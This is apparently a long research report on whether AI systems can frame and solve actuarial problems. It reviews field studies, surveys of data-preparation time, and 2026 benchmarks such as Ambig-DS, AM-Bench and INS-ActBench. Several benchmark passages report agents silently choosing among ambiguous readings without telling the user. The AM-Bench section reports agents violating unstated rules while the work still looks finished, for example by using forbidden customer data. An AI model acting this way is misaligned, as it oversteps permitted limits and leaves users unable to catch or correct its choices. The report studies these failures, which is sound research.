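Two field studies show people choosing a problem at work. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) is based on one author's six months as a data scientist at a large American internet company. A subsidiary, called CarCorp in the paper, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

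Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Since dealers had different rules, the data scientists would have to predict which dealer would accept which person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had accepted, so there wasn't enough data.

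The team turned to credit scores because these weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, whose boundaries differed between suppliers. The business analysts then pointed out that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the task became predicting whether someone's score was above 500. Many people were in the 476 to 525 range, where the best model was only slightly better than chance. Free data on incomes by postcode didn't help, and the company eventually halted the project.

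More calculation might have improved these predictions, but it couldn't have shown whether a score above 500 was the right thing to predict. Even with a perfect model, CarCorp wouldn't have known which dealer would finance whom, or whether that would stop dealers from leaving. CarCorp mostly lacked information. It needed the dealers' own records to find out, and the dealers had little incentive to share them.

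The team also kept changing the question as it tried to answer it. Simon would have expected this, and so would Rittel and Webber, who say people come to understand a problem by working on solutions. The danger is that a substitute question can replace the original. When the business analyst explained why the project had failed, he talked about how hard it is to tell bad credit scores apart, and no longer about what makes a good lead. This is a single project, and Passi and Barocas chose it because the framing was unusually visible, but they say they saw similar things in other projects at the company.

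### Why British actuaries disagreed

British actuaries had a longer and more consequential dispute about how to value promises that insurers might have to keep decades later. *Model migration and rough edges* (van der Heide, 2019) reconstructs it from documents and 43 interviews. In the 1970s and 1980s, life insurers sold many pension policies that let customers convert a lump sum into an income at a guaranteed rate, for example £10 a year for every £100. Market rates were then typically above £15, so the guarantee looked worthless and insurers set little aside for it. By the late 1990s, interest rates had fallen, people were living longer, and the guarantees had become expensive.

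Traditional actuaries used what van der Heide calls "real-world" models. They estimated the likelihood of future events using past data and their own judgement, and erred on the side of caution. A newer group wanted to use market-based models from finance, which value a promise at the price of investments that would pay out the same amounts in the same circumstances. In principle this requires no forecast, because those investments already have a market price.

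Suppose a guarantee has a one in ten chance of costing the insurer £100. Ignoring interest and any margin for caution, its value is £10 in a real-world model. If a bank would charge £14 to take over the risk, its value is £14 in a market-based model. Both figures are correct, because the insurer would pay £10 on average if it kept the risk and £14 to get rid of it today. Better data might change the £10 to £11, but it would not determine which figure the insurer should report. The choice of model can also change what the insurer does. Andrew Smith, an actuary on the market-based side, told van der Heide that buying protection always looks like a good idea in a model based on market prices, because the model is built to treat those prices as fair. In a model based on history, the insurer may be paying extra for peace of mind.

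Some of the dispute was about calculation. Traditional valuations typically used a single cautious scenario, which is a poor way to estimate the cost of a guarantee that pays out only in some circumstances. Better methods had existed since the 1980s, but actuaries rarely used them. Equitable Life, which had sold especially costly guarantees, ran into such trouble that its policyholders lost an estimated £4.1 billion. Better real-world models might have revealed the danger earlier.

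The British regulator ended the argument in the mid-2000s by requiring insurers to use market-based values. According to van der Heide, the scandal had weakened the actuaries' authority, and the new models appealed partly because they seemed to replace actuarial judgement with a single objective answer. But judgement was soon needed again, because no market sells a perfect match for a life insurance policy. Some European insurers had given guarantees lasting 60 or 70 years when the longest German government bonds ran for 30, so European regulators had to choose an interest rate for years with no market prices. Extending the low market rates of the time could have made some insurers look insolvent. The regulators chose a method that generally ignored market rates beyond 20 years and moved towards a higher long-term rate, which made the insurers' obligations look smaller. Some of van der Heide's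 interviewees called the choice "overtly political".

### Information, skill and authority

In most of these cases, the people who framed the problem badly were missing a fact, such as that the gamma rays were still in the mutation count or that the particle sizes weren't a sample. Knowing which fact to look for takes skill, but that skill seems to fit Simon's explanation that people recognise a feature and recall what usually goes with it. None of the arguments for a separate skill shows that a machine couldn't do the same with enough knowledge and access to the right records and people. Getting that access may be the hard part, since even CarCorp's staff couldn't get the dealers' records.

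Choosing the purpose is the exception because it can require authority, which being better at framing doesn't confer. An actuary or a machine can explain that the guarantee is worth £10 on one reading and £14 on the other, and ask which one the insurer needs. A capable machine might even guess correctly. But where people want different things, someone with the authority to choose between them has to decide.

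So framing a problem differs from solving it mainly in the information it needs, and partly in who is entitled to decide. The difference in who decides would remain however capable machines became, but it may not keep many hours of work from being automated, because an insurer that has decided it wants the mean reserve before reinsurance can tell the actuary or the machine in one sentence.

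## How much professional time goes on framing and data preparation?

The strong version of the claim about actuaries is that framing and data preparation take up most of their hours. People who make a similar claim about other analysts usually say that 80% of an analyst's time goes on preparing data. That figure grew out of rough estimates by data-mining researchers in the 1990s, which covered much more than data preparation, and later surveys mostly give lower figures. In a 2008 survey, actuaries estimated that they spent about a quarter of their time on data problems. Almost nobody seems to have tried to measure how much time goes on framing.

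### Where the 80% came from

Data mining means searching large databases for useful patterns. Williams and Huang (1996), in *Modelling the KDD Process*, described a project to help NRMA, a large Australian insurer, set its premiums. They wrote that everything other than the mining itself accounted for up to 95% of the effort in data mining projects, and acknowledged relying on anecdotes and their own experience. Piatetsky-Shapiro, Brachman and colleagues (1996), in *An Overview of Issues in Developing Industrial Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, put the mining step at 15% to 25% of the effort, leaving 75% to 85% for everything else. They did not explain who made this estimate or how.

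But "everything else" included learning what the business wanted, cleaning the data, choosing a model, and testing and interpreting the results. In an actuary's job, that would be roughly every stage except calculation. So these estimates support the idea that calculation is a small part of the work, but they don't show how the rest is divided.

By 2003 some writers were applying the number more narrowly. Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2003), in *Data Preparation for Data Mining*, wrote that cleaning and preparation generally take about 80% of "data engineering effort", and gave no source. Dasu and Johnson (2003), in *Exploratory Data Mining and Data Cleaning*, gave 80% "in our experience" for cleaning and exploring data together. They worked at AT&T, where colleagues often asked them to analyse data sets they had never seen. An actuary who values the same insurer's reserves every year probably has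 less cleaning and exploring to do each time.

The New York Times later reported a range of 50% to 80%, based on "interviews and expert estimates", as quoted in Thoughtworks' *Let Data Scientists be Data Mungers*. An EU report on research data repeats 80% as a rule of thumb, and Bruno (2020) remarks in *Cost of Data Wrangling* that it isn't clear how that figure was derived.

### Shares of people and shares of time

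The survey cited most often for the 80% figure is from CrowdFlower, a company that sold data-cleaning services and so had a reason to stress the problem. According to CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report* (2016), three in five of the data scientists surveyed spent "the most time" cleaning and organising data, and another 19% spent the most time collecting it. A Forbes article, quoted in Guess's *Survey Shows Data Scientists Spend Most of Their Time Cleaning Data*, turned these shares of people into shares of time. It said that data scientists spend 60% of their time cleaning data and 19% collecting it, which makes about 80%. The survey's sample was only about 80 people.

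The share of respondents who name cleaning as their most time-consuming activity can differ greatly from the share of time they spend on it. Suppose every respondent is a data scientist who spends 25% of the week cleaning data and 15% on each of five other activities. Then 100% of respondents would name cleaning.

*Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data* (2020), a blog post that traces the claim and rejects it, also mistakes CrowdFlower's percentages for shares of time. It quotes a 2015 article as reporting that business analysts spend 50% to 90% of their time preparing data. This was probably a garbled version of a survey for the software company Xplenty. According to BigDATAwire (2015), 30% of the analysts surveyed spent that much of their time on cleaning, so most of the others presumably spent less than half.

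CrowdFlower's later surveys don't settle the matter either. In 2019, under its new name Figure Eight, the company found that 73.5% of technical respondents spent at least a quarter of their time managing, cleaning or labelling data. The average share of time could be anywhere from about 18%, if those people spent exactly a quarter of their time on it and the rest spent none, to about 80%, if those people spent all their time on it and the rest spent just under a quarter. The survey therefore doesn't show that the average is far below 80%, as the blog post suggests.

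### Surveys that did ask about time

In a 2003 poll, the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets asked readers what percentage of time in their projects went on "data cleaning and preparation". *Poll Results* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2003) reports 187 answers, with a median of about 65% to 70%. The poll is the best support for a figure near 80%, but readers chose whether to answer, and the question covered only data-mining projects, not whole working weeks.

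A 2020 survey by Anaconda, which distributes data-science software, found a lower figure. According to *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists’ Time, Survey Finds*, respondents spent about 45% of their time on data preparation (19 points loading data and the rest cleaning it) and another 21% on visualisation. The figure rises to 66% if visualisation counts as exploring the data and exploration is grouped with cleaning, as Dasu and Johnson do.

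In 2018 Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, asked people how they divided their time in a typical project. The 2020 blog post reports that 11% went on gathering data and 15% on cleaning it. Business Over Broadway (2019) gives 23% for cleaning overall, 27% for data analysts and 20% for research scientists. The two sources may have averaged the answers differently, but even 23% is far below 80%.

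Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues asked the question more carefully in *Data Scientists in Software Teams*, a study of Microsoft employees. They invited 2,397 people who worked with data or were interested in it, and 793 replied. After a trial run, they changed the question from percentages of time to hours per week, which people can probably recall more accurately. They used the 532 usable answers to sort people into nine groups. One group, the "Data Preparers", spent about 25% of their time querying data and 20% preparing it, according to BigDATAwire (2018).

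All of these figures depend on memory, because none of the surveys used diaries, observation or computer logs. Kim and colleagues' hours are the closest to a measurement. The results also don't show a trend, because each survey asked different people about different lists of activities.

### What analysts describe in interviews

Interviews give a better idea of why the work is slow. Kandel, Paepcke and colleagues (2012), in *Enterprise Data Analysis and Visualization*, interviewed 35 analysts at 25 organisations, including insurers. They divided the work into discovery (finding the data and learning what each field means), wrangling (combining and converting it), profiling (checking its quality), modelling and reporting. Discovery and wrangling were often the most tedious and time-consuming stages. One analyst had to combine customer support records from several systems that each organised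 data differently. Of the 35 analysts, 21 worked with data in at least three formats.

Kandel and colleagues recruited analysts through their own contacts, mostly in Northern California, and say they did not set out to measure how common anything was. Their interviews do show that how analysts spend their time depends on whether colleagues do some of the data work. Twelve analysts had IT staff extract the data for them. The best programmers did more of the extraction themselves, so they spent more time on the early stages. An analyst who spends 10% of the week on data preparation may do so because someone else at the company does most of it.

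Preparing data is also hard to separate from analysing it. Wongsuphasawat, Liu and Heer (2019), in *Goals, Process, and Challenges of Exploratory Data Analysis*, interviewed 18 analysts and found that they explored data both to check its quality and to learn something new. Dasu and Johnson write that an "interesting" pattern often turns out to be an error in the data, so an analyst investigating one doesn't know in advance whether the time will count as preparation or analysis.

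### What exists for actuaries

*Dirty Data on Both Sides of the Pond* (Campbell, Francis and colleagues, 2008) reports the most useful survey of actuaries on this subject. Seventy-four people, mainly actuaries in property and accident insurance in Britain and North America, reported what percentage of their own and their staff's effort went on "investigating and rectifying data quality issues". Their answers ranged from 1% to 80%, with a mean of 26.5% and a median of 25%. Actuaries at insurers averaged 25.0% and consultants 26.9%.

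Some of the problems were basic. One company reported the amounts it insured homes for in units of $10,000 instead of $1,000, so they looked ten times too small. Another, one of the ten largest insurers in its state, filed all its personal car insurance data under a miscellaneous code that the usual price review leaves out.

The 26.5% could be too high or too low as an estimate of the time spent on data preparation. Campbell and colleagues sent the survey to members of committees on data, who may see or notice more data problems than most actuaries, which would make the figure too high. But the question was about faults, so the figure may leave out time spent finding, joining and defining records that have nothing wrong with them.

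Another figure looks much smaller. Insurance Times reports that half the participants at an Ernst & Young roundtable said their actuarial team spent three to five person-days a month correcting data. That would be 3% to 5% of the time of a team of five working 20 days each, but 15% to 25% for an actuary working alone.

Other departments may do much of the data preparation for actuaries, as with the analysts Kandel and colleagues studied. For *Actuaries and data*, Makris and Gupta polled participants at a Singapore insurance conference in 2020. Of the 60 who answered, 82% felt they had little influence, or less than they should, over their organisation's data processes. Makris and Gupta conclude that most actuaries accept data instead of shaping how it is collected and checked. If so, an insurer could spend far more hours on data preparation than its actuaries do.

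The US government's occupational database takes a different approach and lists what people in each job do. O*NET OnLine gives 15 tasks for actuaries, which divide among the five stages roughly like this:

| Stage | Count | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 3 | Planning new or improved lines of business with colleagues; finding a fair basis for distributing surplus; deciding what contracts provide |
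| Preparing the data | 0 | |
| Choosing the model and assumptions | 2 | Estimating rates of death, illness and retirement; constructing probability tables |
| Calculating | 3 | Working out premiums and reserves; designing and reviewing insurance and pension plans; helping to price corporate securities |
| Explaining and signing | 6 | Explaining technical matters and helping to set company policy; advising clients; advising financial institutions; testifying to public agencies; testifying in court; explaining contract changes to customers |
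| None of these | 1 | Negotiating reinsurance |

Several tasks could reasonably fit another category. Designing a pension plan involves framing as well as calculation, and moving it to framing would change the counts to four framing tasks and two calculation tasks. The count of zero for data preparation is less open to question, but it mostly reflects O*NET's practice of describing tasks by what actuaries produce. "Working out premiums and reserves" would cover all the work in the invented reserve example, including the search for duplicate claims.

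Counting tasks also doesn't show how actuaries divide their time. Testifying in court and calculating reserves each count as one task, though many actuaries probably spend months on reserves and never testify. O*NET's separate list of general work activities does include data work. VaView's *Actuaries*, which republishes the scores, gives 92.75% for "processing information", which includes compiling, verifying and calculating. These scores can't be shares of the working week either, because "analyzing data or information" scores 94.75% and the two add up to more than 100%.

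### The missing figure for framing

None of these surveys measures time spent on framing separately. Kaggle's list of activities runs from gathering data to communicating findings but doesn't include deciding what the project should find out. Kandel and colleagues mention that analysts often translated broad business questions into specific analytic tasks, but don't count this among their five kinds of work. Kim and colleagues asked separately about time in meetings, which presumably includes some framing and much else.

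Using the 80% figure to show that framing and data preparation dominate professional work probably merges different things. The 1996 estimates included framing, but also model choice and interpretation. Most later surveys left framing out or counted it within other categories. Some merging is fair, because a call to the claims department can both explain an odd number and change the question. But removing duplicate claims and deciding what a reserve is for are very different tasks to automate, so a combined total doesn't help much in judging how much of the work could be automated.

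If fixing data problems takes 26.5% of actuaries' time, framing and the rest of data preparation would have to take another 23.5% for the total to reach half. That is quite possible, especially for consultants who take on new clients. But an actuary who repeats the same valuation every quarter may frame it once and then spend very little time on framing for years. The first half of the strong claim is therefore unproven, and the 80% figure does little to support it.

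### Whether AI has shortened data preparation

All of these surveys are from 2020 or earlier, before current AI tools, so the shares could be quite different now. Good measurements of the change are hard to find. Higgins (2025), in *Why you’re probably wasting 40% of your time on data preparation*, says scientists and engineers still spend 40% or more of their time on data preparation, but wrote this for JMP, which sells software to reduce that time. The gap between this figure and Anaconda's 45% doesn't measure time saved by AI, because the two figures describe different professions.

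The evidence is better on which parts of the work developers have tried to automate. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 AI agents, systems that carry out data-science tasks in many steps using tools such as code and databases. Most were designed mainly to explore data, visualise it and build models, with little attention to understanding the business problem. This fits the idea that framing is harder to automate, but developers may also have avoided it because it is hard to test. The review covered what the agents attempted, not how much time they saved, and AI models have improved a lot since then.

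Two respondents to the 2008 survey said data problems affected fewer than 5% of their projects, and credited their companies' efforts to clean up data. Large reductions in data problems were apparently possible even with the tools of that time. If AI has since made such reductions common, the 26.5% figure is too high for today's actuaries, and the claim that framing and data preparation fill most of their hours depends even more on how much time framing takes.

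## Can AI systems work out which problem they should solve?

The second half of the strong claim about actuaries is that machines can't frame problems. Tests published in 2026 had mixed results. Good AI models usually identify the problem when the description contains everything needed to do so. If the description leaves a choice open, most AI agents have made the choice themselves without inviting the user to correct it. Some models handle these cases much better than others, and developers can train agents to ask more often.

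### Competition problems rewritten as stories

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, took problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and from an easier set called MATH-500, and rewrote them as stories. Their benchmark, ContextMATH, has two kinds of story. The plain kind moves the same quantities into a realistic setting. The other kind, which they wrote only for AIME, also hides some conditions in small puzzles, so the solver has to work out numbers that the original simply gave. One problem from AIME 2025 looks roughly like this in its three versions:

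| Version | Problem |
|---|---|
| Original | Count the ordered triples of positive whole numbers, none larger than 3⁶, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. |
| Plain story | Three components of an energy system have positive values of at most 729 units. Count the combinations whose cubes add up to a number divisible by 2,187. |
| Story with hidden conditions | Three drones each fly a positive whole number of steps, which must stay below a certain power of 3. A count of 250 is allowed and 2,000 is not. The cubes must add up to a multiple of some power of 3. A total of 8,748 works and 1,458 does not. Count the combinations. |

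In all three versions, the answer is the remainder when the count is divided by 1,000. In the drone story, the limit must be 729, the only power of 3 between 250 and 2,000. The total must be a multiple of 3⁷, because 1,458 is twice 3⁶ and 8,748 is four times 3⁷.

Cao and colleagues tested 61 models. GPT-5, one of the strongest, solved 90% of the original AIME 2025 problems, 80% of the plain stories and 66.7% of the stories with hidden conditions. On AIME 2024 its score fell less, from 90% to 83.3% and 80%. Each year has only 30 problems and GPT-5 had one attempt at each, so the 2025 percentages represent 27, 24 and 20 correct answers. A difference of three problems could be chance, but nearly every model did worse on the stories than on the original problems. Open models lost an average of 13 percentage points on the plain stories and 34 on the stories with hidden conditions, while proprietary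 models lost 13 and 20.

To find out why, Cao and colleagues looked at stories that three other models got wrong after solving the original version. They had GPT-5 classify the mistakes, and it attributed about 80% to the translation from story to mathematics. They also asked models to state the underlying problem without solving it. GPT-5 did so correctly 81.4% of the time, as judged by another AI model. This measure is fairly rough, because even when GPT-5 solved a story, its separate statement of the problem was judged correct only 85.6% of the time. It had presumably identified the right problem in most of the other 14.4%, since it solved them.

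The stories with hidden conditions are a poor test of framing because they also require more calculation. In their instructions for writing these stories, Cao and colleagues asked for a more difficult problem with irrelevant details. The fall from 80% to 66.7% therefore combines at least two effects, so the fall from 90% to 80% is the better guide to framing.

Some stories also seem to be faulty. The drones' steps must stay "below" the threshold, which rules out 729, but the original problem allows it. Excluding 729 removes 12,313 of the 885,735 triples and changes the final answer from 735 to 422, so a model that took the story literally would be marked wrong. In Cao and colleagues' detailed example of a mistranslation, DeepSeek R1 assumed that the front edge of a platform "184 meters long and 17 meters wide" measured 17 metres, but the original problem requires 184. R1's reading seems at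 least as natural. Three experts checked the stories, and two examples don't show how common such faults are, but bad writing probably explains some of the lost points.

Cao and colleagues also tried to train models in this ability. Training on a mixture of stories and ordinary problems raised one small open model's accuracy on the plain AIME 2024 stories from 11% to 52.5%, compared with 39% for training on ordinary problems alone. Training a model only to turn stories into abstract problems for a solver lowered accuracy. Qwen3-14B solved 57.7% of the stories directly, 56.2% when an untrained copy translated them first, and 24.6% when a trained copy did. This fits Simon's view that structuring a problem is part of ordinary problem solving, but one unsuccessful training method is weak evidence.

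All the models in this study are from 2025 or earlier, and AI has become far better at mathematics since then, so current models would probably score much higher. A more lasting limitation is that each story is supposed to have one correct translation and contain everything the solver needs, which would leave an actuary little framing to do.

### From descriptions to optimisation models

Some researchers test AI systems on a more practical kind of translation, turning a description into an optimisation model with quantities to choose, a goal and limits. For example, a company might choose how many lorries to send on each route to deliver every order as cheaply as possible. Once someone has written the model correctly, standard software can usually find the best answer. According to *OPT-Engine* (2026), even small AI models scored above 95% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while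 accuracy on the hardest benchmark for writing optimisation models was below 50%.

Most of these benchmarks put all the right numbers in the problem description. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) moved the numbers into separate tables and made some of them harder to get. For example, the AI model might have to calculate profit from revenue and expenses, or forecast next month's demand from past months. Some tables also had irrelevant columns. The paper tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and the best scores were about 0.77. A score of 1 means the program found the correct best value, and near misses earn partial credit.

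Irrelevant columns did little harm at first, but scores fell when Liu and colleagues added columns that resembled the relevant ones. Actuaries have the same difficulty with the different meanings of "reserves".

But a low score here may reflect poor programming rather than poor framing. Each AI model had one attempt to write its answer in AMPL, a specialist language, and any program that failed to run scored zero. Some models forecast a number correctly but then left it out of the program.

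Models can do much better when they have a chance to correct such errors. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 small open models that could run their programs, see the results and revise, without further training or any hint of the right answer. Across nine benchmarks, one model's average accuracy rose from 46% to 65%, and another's from 18% to 67%. The best result was 73%.

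Luo and colleagues also had the models write out the quantities, goal and limits before programming, and keep that description up to date. This raised one model's accuracy from 37% to 56% but did not improve several others', including the newest model's. So writing the formulation down first does not reliably help, at least for models of this size.

Running a program can expose a missing number or contradictory limits, but it can't reveal that the company wanted the fastest deliveries rather than the cheapest.

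### When the instructions leave a choice open

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, tested what AI agents do when they lack that kind of information. They took tasks in the style of data-science competitions and removed information from the instructions, so that 51 tasks no longer identified what to predict and 61 others no longer explained how the predictions would be scored. The tasks were then underspecified, meaning that the instructions and data fitted more than one reasonable reading.

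One of the original tasks is to predict how many bicycles people will rent each hour, a number stored in a column called "count". The altered version renames this column "val_1" and adds a column called "val_2", with instructions only to predict "the value". Stoisser and colleagues made the new column by reordering the original numbers, and tried to make it about as easy to predict as the real one. They then checked whether six methods, including statistical tests and other AI models, could identify the real target. The best was right 63% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing in a sample of 51.

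Five agents attempted each task in three conditions:

- with the full instructions
- with the altered instructions and no invitation to ask anything
- with the altered instructions and the chance to ask one question of up to 50 words, which another AI model answered truthfully.

GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.61 to 0.32 when the target was unclear, and recovered to 0.52 when the agent could ask about it. When they could not ask, the five agents predicted the wrong target in 39% to 63% of tasks.

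GPT-5.4's 63% error rate is only somewhat worse than guessing. Stoisser and colleagues built the two columns to be indistinguishable, so an agent that guessed would be wrong about half the time. The rate may be higher than that because agents could also invent a third target. In the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash treated the two columns as rentals by casual and registered users and added them together. Its score fell from 0.937 to 0.692, and returned to 0.937 when it could ask questions.

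More importantly, the agents hardly ever flagged the choice. GPT-5.4 told the user about its assumption and invited a correction in 4% of its runs, and the other four agents never did. In another 65% of runs, GPT-5.4 named its chosen target in its final summary, so an attentive user might have caught some of the mistakes.

With the invented claims triangle, an agent that picked one explanation for the jump in payments and used it to calculate a reserve would be doing much the same as these agents did. A reserve estimate of £119.4 million is far more useful with a note that it assumes no change in how quickly the insurer pays claims.

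Leaving out the measure of success did less damage. In one task, the agent must predict whether aerial photographs contain a cactus. The original instructions explain that the score depends on how well the agent's probabilities rank photographs with a cactus above those without. The altered version mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure", so the agent can't tell whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. In a similar task about requests for free pizza, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted yes-or-no answers when the hidden measure needed probabilities, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340. When it could ask questions, its score rose to 0.609.

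Average scores in these 61 tasks fell by only 0.04 to 0.09. Stoisser and colleagues count 16% to 62% of the runs as silent failures, but for most of the agents these were largely trivial submissions, such as the same prediction for every case. Four of the five agents made almost as many trivial submissions when they learned the measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro made them in 33% of tasks whether or not it could ask. So missing information probably wasn't the main cause. Agents made a serious attempt at the wrong measure in only 5% to 18% of runs.

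### Noticing, asking and using the answer

An agent may solve the wrong problem because it did not notice that there was a choice, because it noticed but did not ask, or because it asked but made poor use of the answer. Each failure calls for a different remedy, and Stoisser and colleagues' results give some idea of how common they are.

When the agents could ask about the target, they were mostly able to use the answer. Both Gemini models predicted the right target in 96% of tasks. GPT-5.4 improved from 27% to 71%, but still chose wrongly in 24%. Some of its questions may have been about something else, and the model playing the client revealed the target only when asked for it directly. Real clients give vaguer answers than this model did, and may change their minds.

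Agents pointed out an unclear target more often than an unclear measure. Stoisser and colleagues checked the agents' reasoning and code for any mention of the ambiguity. When the target was unclear, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly pointed this out in 64% of its runs, GPT-5.4 in 30% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%. When the measure was unclear, none of the five explicitly pointed it out in any run. An agent may not write down everything that influences it, but this evidence suggests that agents often noticed an unclear target and carried on regardless, and that they rarely noticed a missing measure.

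How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the prompt. One prompt told them they could ask a question. A stricter one also told them to ask only if they couldn't solve the task from the instructions and data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of altered tasks on which the agent asked something, and the second is the same percentage for the original tasks, where it didn't need to ask. A perfect agent would score 100 / 0.

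| Agent | Target, "may ask" | Target, stricter prompt | Measure, "may ask" | Measure, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |

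When they were allowed to ask questions, most agents asked about almost everything. Their unnecessary questions were mainly about style, things the instructions already covered, or modelling advice that the answering model wasn't allowed to give. The stricter prompt got rid of nearly all of these, but it also stopped most agents from asking about the missing measure.

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably tell when to ask. That fairly describes four of the agents, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did rather well under the stricter prompt. It asked in 94% of the cases where the target was unclear and 70% of those where the measure was missing, and it never asked unnecessarily. Not asking about the measure could also be the better choice if questions carry a penalty and a sensible default lowers the score by only a few hundredths of a point.

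The agents' main failures were not noticing that a measure was missing and not raising an unclear target with the user. The evidence doesn't suggest that agents can't solve the right problem once they are told what it is.

### Tests of newer models

The agents in Ambig-DS are older than the models released since September 2026. Tests that include newer models show uneven progress.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. Most of the omissions are in tasks where the user wants information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of its runs on these tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

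Even a relevant question often didn't help. When agents asked about an omitted requirement in an information task, they then met it in only 10 of 33 cases. In all four runs of one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and every run failed. A competent assistant would have gone back to the user and explained this. Real clients also ask for things that don't exist, so one well-chosen question is often not enough.

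*NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on instructions about NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns something. The model has to carry out the instruction, declare it impossible or ask the user a question. In one example, a token has an account attached that holds money, and the user wants to give Bob the token but keep the money. If the account is unlocked, the model should withdraw the money and then transfer the token. If it is locked, the model should stop, because transferring the token would give Bob the money too.

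Wang and colleagues built pairs of tasks like this, with identical instructions and one changed fact. GPT-6.1 Sol handled both versions correctly in 42 of 45 pairs. The user never mentions the lock, so the agent has to realise that it matters and look it up. An actuary does something similar when checking the number of closed claims before trusting a claims triangle, but has many more places to look.

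Models did worse when the missing piece was a decision that only the user could make, such as whether to sell a token or rent it out. Ten of the 15 models succeeded in at most 30% of the artificial tasks of this kind. The best model did much better, with an overall score of 0.923. Wang and colleagues calculate this score by averaging the success rates for acting, stopping and asking, so even a model with perfect results for acting and stopping would need to succeed in about 77% of the tasks that call for a question to match it.

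Missing rules may be more dangerous than missing goals, because the work can still look finished. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or made vague the goal, the background information or the rules about what the agent was allowed to do. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in 20,160 runs. An unclear goal reduced the share of runs in which the agent completed the task by 57 percentage points. Unclear rules reduced completion by only 2 points, but they reduced the share of runs that complied with the rules by 73 points.

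Much of that fall was unavoidable, since an agent can't deliberately follow a rule that nobody has mentioned. But Huang and colleagues also estimated that full answers to the agents' own questions would have let them finish a good deal of the incomplete work while preventing few of the violations. An insurer might see nothing wrong with a price even if its agent had used forbidden customer data to set it.

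### Training agents to ask

The prompt had a large effect in Ambig-DS, which suggests that developers can partly influence whether an agent asks questions. Several groups have tried to do this through training.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) treats knowing when to ask and knowing what to ask as separate skills, and trains a model in both. In its example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce future tax), but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A standard model answered immediately and combined the two years incorrectly. The trained model asked which year the user meant, then gave the right figure.

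An agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. On a mixture of vague and clear instructions, it judged correctly whether a question was needed 84% of the time. The second figure is more informative, because an agent that asked about everything would score 100% on the first. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes *HiL-Bench*, a test that penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should.

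Asking more questions doesn't necessarily improve an AI agent's work. In the software tasks in *Asking What Matters* (2026), agents' performance often levelled off or declined as they asked more, and users had more to answer. The researchers therefore trained their model to prefer questions that affect whether the task succeeds and that users are able to answer. For an insurer, "Has the claims department changed how quickly it pays?" probably meets both criteria. "Which growth factor should I use?" matters just as much, but the client would have to do the actuary's job to answer it.

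Researchers usually train and test these agents with simulated users, which cost little and keep answering questions unless programmed to stop. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) makes the training more realistic by limiting how many questions the simulated users will answer and not telling the assistant the limit. It then tests the assistant with real people, who write their own requests and stop when they like.

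In this kind of training, the simulated user usually has a complete specification, and the researchers hide part of it from the agent. Real clients may not have one. Hand's two researchers hadn't realised that "fuel efficiency" could mean two things. Asking them which they meant would have helped, but they would still have had to work out the answer.

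## How well do AI systems do actuarial tasks?

In tests published in 2026, the best AI models got more actuarial exam questions right than a small group of people with actuarial training. The same people did much better than the models on long case studies and spreadsheet work, though newer models have come out since. Almost all of these tests begin after someone has framed the question and supplied the data, so they mostly measure how well AI chooses a model and calculates, the third and fourth stages of an actuary's work.

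### Exam questions from 16 associations

Chen, Lin and Xu (2026), in *INS-ActBench*, collected over 100,000 questions from the exams and sample papers of 16 actuarial associations and kept 12,050 of them. There are three parts:

- 9,749 knowledge questions, each with one correct option.
- 1,149 case-study questions with several correct options. Each comes with a file about a company, averaging 58,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or very roughly 40,000 words.
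- 1,152 practical tasks, in which the model writes code to fill in a spreadsheet or to do a calculation in R, a statistical programming language.

Chen and colleagues tested nine models and five people. These are the percentage scores for the people and three of the models:

| | Knowledge | Case studies | Spreadsheets and R |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 56.3 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
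| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.1 | 43.3 | 65.4 |
| Five people, average | 84.4 | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| Five people, lowest to highest | 70 to 92 | 72 to 86 | 77 to 91 |

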